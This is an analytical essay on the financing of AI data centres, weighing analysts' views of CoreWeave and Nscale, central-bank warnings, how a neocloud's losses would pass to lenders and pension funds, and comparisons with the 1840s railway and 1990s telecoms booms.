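Goldman disclosed that it owned more than 1% of CoreWeave, a stake worth over $300 million at the time, and was helping to manage a planned sale of the company's securities. It therefore benefits if investors believe CoreWeave can raise the money. Goldman also prepared the forecast that Nscale would have $1.5 billion of revenue in 2026, which now looks far too high. None of this makes Borges wrong about prepayments, but it is a reason to rely more on the parts of her argument that outsiders can check.

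Another optimist, Evan Schlossman, is a principal at Neostellar Capital, which owns a stake in CoreWeave. He rejects the critics' view of CoreWeave's debts (Edwards, 2026, *CoreWeave investor explains*). The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that demand will last, citing customers' renewals of contracts for old chips. SemiAnalysis sells data to the industry, but others can verify the renewals.

Some analysts doubt the demand for AI computing. In September, Bernstein judged CoreWeave the company most exposed to a slowdown in training, the computing that AI labs use to create new models. Insider Monkey's *Bernstein Flags CoreWeave as Most Exposed to an AI Training Slowdown* reports that neocloud shares had fallen sharply after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a more measured approach to developing the most advanced models. Labs could therefore choose to use less computing even while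 their sales were growing. The risk is significant because development and other internal work accounted for more than half of Anthropic's computing costs in the second quarter.

Analysts' forecasts of CoreWeave's share price have varied too widely to be much use. In August, targets ranged from $74 to $250, according to Insider Monkey's *Wall Street Sees CoreWeave Anywhere From $74 to $250*, which attributes the spread to almost incompatible ways of valuing the company. The broker Rosenblatt Securities had set the $250 target in June, when the shares cost about $101. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ:CRWV) Now Covered by Analysts at Rosenblatt Securities* (Johansen, 2026) gives the implied gain as 148%. By early December the shares had lost about half their value. Rezaei cut her target from $74 to $51, and the price then fell below $51.

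Early pessimists also have a mixed record. Days before CoreWeave's listing, the technology writer Ed Zitron attacked the company in *CoreWeave Is A Time Bomb* (Zitron, 2025) and called the listing the first major one of an AI "hype bubble". Investors who bought at the $40 IPO price and held were still ahead in December 2026, and CoreWeave had delivered more than a gigawatt of computing. But a company with heavy debts can operate normally for years before a refinancing fails, so CoreWeave's survival so far does not prove him wrong.

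CoreWeave's shares fell about 10% to $55.70 on the day of Rezaei's report, wiping out the gain since Goldman's upgrade. The report may not have been the only cause. *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026) reports that a South Korean neocloud's IPO also went badly that week and that the price of CoreWeave's debt fell again. The analysts in that article pointed out that indebted neoclouds had other ways to raise money.

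### Warnings from the Bank of England and the IMF

The Bank of England has no shares to sell and has information about the financial system that private analysts lack. Its *Financial Stability Report* (Bank of England, 2026), published on 26 November, said that AI investment had supported global growth and warned that the financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made stress in one area more likely to spread to another.

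The Bank warned mostly about how companies pay for data centres, and did not forecast that the data centres would stand empty. It cited uncertainty about how quickly developers can build and how much companies will eventually earn from AI. It also suggested that heavy investment in AI may be helping to push up global interest rates, which would make that investment harder to finance.

The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade ratings.

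The Bank's broadest measure of hyperscalers' potential exposure is just over $4 trillion, which includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). It estimates the companies' obligations rather than their losses. Some of these obligations are contracts that neoclouds rely on, so a commitment that adds to Microsoft's exposure can make a loan to Nscale safer.

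The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was less worried about debt a year earlier. In October 2025 its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that an AI crash would hurt shareholders but was unlikely to cause a wider financial crisis, because borrowing paid for little of the investment. The BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reports that by December the IMF and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had both warned that share prices could fall. Gourinchas's argument has since weakened, because borrowing now pays for much more of the construction.

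Central banks have good reason to lean towards caution, because the public blames them far more for missing a crisis than for warning of one that never comes. The Bank's report is therefore weak evidence that losses will occur, though it is strong evidence that they could spread if they did.

### How a neocloud's losses would reach lenders and pension funds

Cape Fear Advisors (2026) examined seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* and found that income from each customer contract first repays the loan for that contract. The parent company receives only what remains, and it must pay interest on its bonds, repay its suppliers' credit and put its own money into new sites. At the pace of the third quarter, 43% to 62% of the principal due in 2027 is outside those seven deals.

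In its first year, one of the invented neocloud's halls collects $350 million in rent and spends $60 million on running costs and $240 million on loan payments, leaving $50 million for the parent. If rent fell by 14%, to $300 million, the hall could still pay its own lenders in full, but the parent would receive nothing from it to pay bondholders. This order of payment helps explain why lenders might accept about 7% on a loan backed by contracts but demand 16% on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds.

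Shareholders would lose money first, including many ordinary savers whose pension funds own shares through index funds. Unsecured bondholders, typically investment funds, insurers and pension funds, would be next. Banks and private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, usually provide the loans for particular sites. They would lose money on those loans only if the rent and the sale of the equipment could not cover the debt.

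Banks can also lose money indirectly through their loans to private credit funds. Those funds rarely sell their loans on an open market, so they may take months to report a fall in value. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank of England supported a test of how private markets would behave under stress.

CoreWeave alone is probably too small to cause a crisis. If it defaulted and lenders lost half of the $46.9 billion it owes, they would lose about $23 billion. That is less than a tenth of what American banks normally earn in a year, and banks would bear only part of the loss. Nscale's debt is about an eighth the size of CoreWeave's.

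A glut would be more dangerous, because many borrowers would be in trouble for the same reason. Lenders that took over failed data centres would rent out the chips for whatever they could get. That would push down rents for surviving neoclouds and reduce the value of the chips securing other loans. Hyperscalers borrow far more than neoclouds do, which may be why the fund managers in November considered hyperscalers' bonds a more likely source of a credit crisis than private credit, by 38% to 30%. But hyperscalers can also use large profits from their other businesses to repay their debts.

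### Railways, telecoms and AI data centres

Investors have paid for large networks ahead of demand before. In Britain in the 1840s, they rushed to buy shares in new railways, and Parliament passed more than 260 railway Acts in 1846. In the United States, telecoms companies spent heavily on fibre-optic cable and other equipment after a 1996 law opened the industry to more competition. The historical figures below are widely cited estimates.

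| | British railways, 1840s | US telecoms, 1996–2002 | AI data centres, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | About 7% of national income in 1847 | More than $500 billion in five years | Up to $740 billion in one year by four hyperscalers |
| Main source of money | Shareholders, paying in instalments | Debt | Hyperscalers' profits, with growing debt |
| Unused capacity | Companies never built about a third of the approved mileage | Carriers used under 5% of long-distance fibre | Little in 2026 |
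| Supplier finance | Limited | About $8 billion promised by Lucent alone | Up to $118 billion of guarantees from Nvidia |
| Investors' losses | Railway shares fell by about two-thirds from 1845 to 1850 | About $2 trillion of market value | CoreWeave's shares fell about 73% from their 2025 high |

Telecoms investment averaged roughly 1% of American national income a year. The four hyperscalers' planned investment for 2026 equals a little over 2%, although some of that money will go abroad or is unrelated to AI. By this rough measure, the AI boom is larger than the telecoms boom and much smaller than the railway boom.

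The amount of unused fibre overstates how much telecoms companies wasted. Once a company had dug a trench, extra strands cost little, so it made sense to lay more than it needed at first. AI chips cost far more relative to the rest of the site, so a neocloud would not buy spares on that scale.

### Forecasts of demand

Telecoms executives justified their spending by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would have meant it was increasing about 12.5-fold each year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who has studied both the railway and the telecoms booms, and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that traffic was roughly doubling each year. Demand was growing very fast, but companies that believed the claim built far too much.

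Anthropic's revenue did grow about 12-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to its accounts, so the optimists have better evidence than the telecoms executives had. But growth slowed to 47% in the latest quarter, a rate that would multiply revenue by 4.7 over a year, and it would have to slow much further as the company got larger. A builder that assumed the earlier rate would continue to 2028 would repeat the telecoms executives' mistake, even though the original figure was correct.

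Present shortages are also weaker evidence against a later glut than they seem. Manufacturers struggled to meet orders for fibre in 2000, shortly before the telecoms crash. But that demand came from companies building networks, and the price of using those networks was already falling. In 2026 the price of using AI chips has been rising, which is one of the best reasons to think the AI boom is not yet where telecoms was in 2000.

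### Contracts and supplier loans

Nscale has signed contracts for most of what it plans to build, whereas railway companies built lines with no guarantee of passengers. Telecoms companies also signed long-term contracts for capacity, but often with one another. Some, including Global Crossing and Qwest, swapped capacity and counted the deals as revenue. Such contracts gave sellers little protection when the buyers were in just as much financial trouble.

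The comparison with telecoms therefore depends on who the customers are. Microsoft and Anthropic have large sales. A young customer that depends on investors' money, such as Figure AI, is more like the telecoms start-ups.

Suppliers lent freely to their customers in the telecoms boom. By 2000, Lucent, the largest American maker of telecoms equipment, had promised customers financing equal to nearly a quarter of its annual sales. In 2001 it refused to lend more to one of them, Winstar, which was building a wireless network, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy within weeks.

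Nvidia's guarantees equal about a quarter of its annualised revenue, almost the same proportion as at Lucent. But Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent was and could absorb much larger losses. The two cases are more alike for the companies that depend on such support. Nscale, like Winstar, could run out of money because its supplier became more cautious, even if customers still wanted what it was building.

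### What remains after a crash

Both earlier networks proved useful. Britain's railways grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850, and passenger journeys more than quadrupled over the next 20 years. Spare American fibre later carried broadband and video. Those benefits came too late for many of the original investors. Global Crossing listed $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in 2002, and a new investor then bought a majority of the company for $250 million.

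Many railway shareholders had also paid only a deposit and still owed the rest, which companies demanded in instalments after prices had begun to fall. Buyers of Nscale's shares would owe nothing more, but if the company had to sell new shares at a low price, they would have to invest again or accept a smaller stake.

Chips age much faster than railway tracks or fibre, which makes the AI boom riskier for investors in one way. Fibre could sit unused for ten years and still work, while a chip left idle for four years has lost most of its commercial life. Someone who bought Nscale's West Virginia campus after a bankruptcy would get a useful building and power plant but might have to replace the chips, which account for most of the cost.

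Fast ageing would also shorten a glut. Owners would retire old chips and stop ordering new ones, so surplus capacity would shrink within a few years, as it did after H100 rents fell in 2025.

The railway and telecoms booms cannot show how likely investors are to lose money in the present one. People remember those booms because so many investors lost money, and they seldom mention investments that critics called excessive but that paid off, such as Amazon's early spending on cloud data centres. The two booms are more useful for showing how investors can lose money on a technology that succeeds, because demand can arrive later than the builders expected, after their debts have come due.
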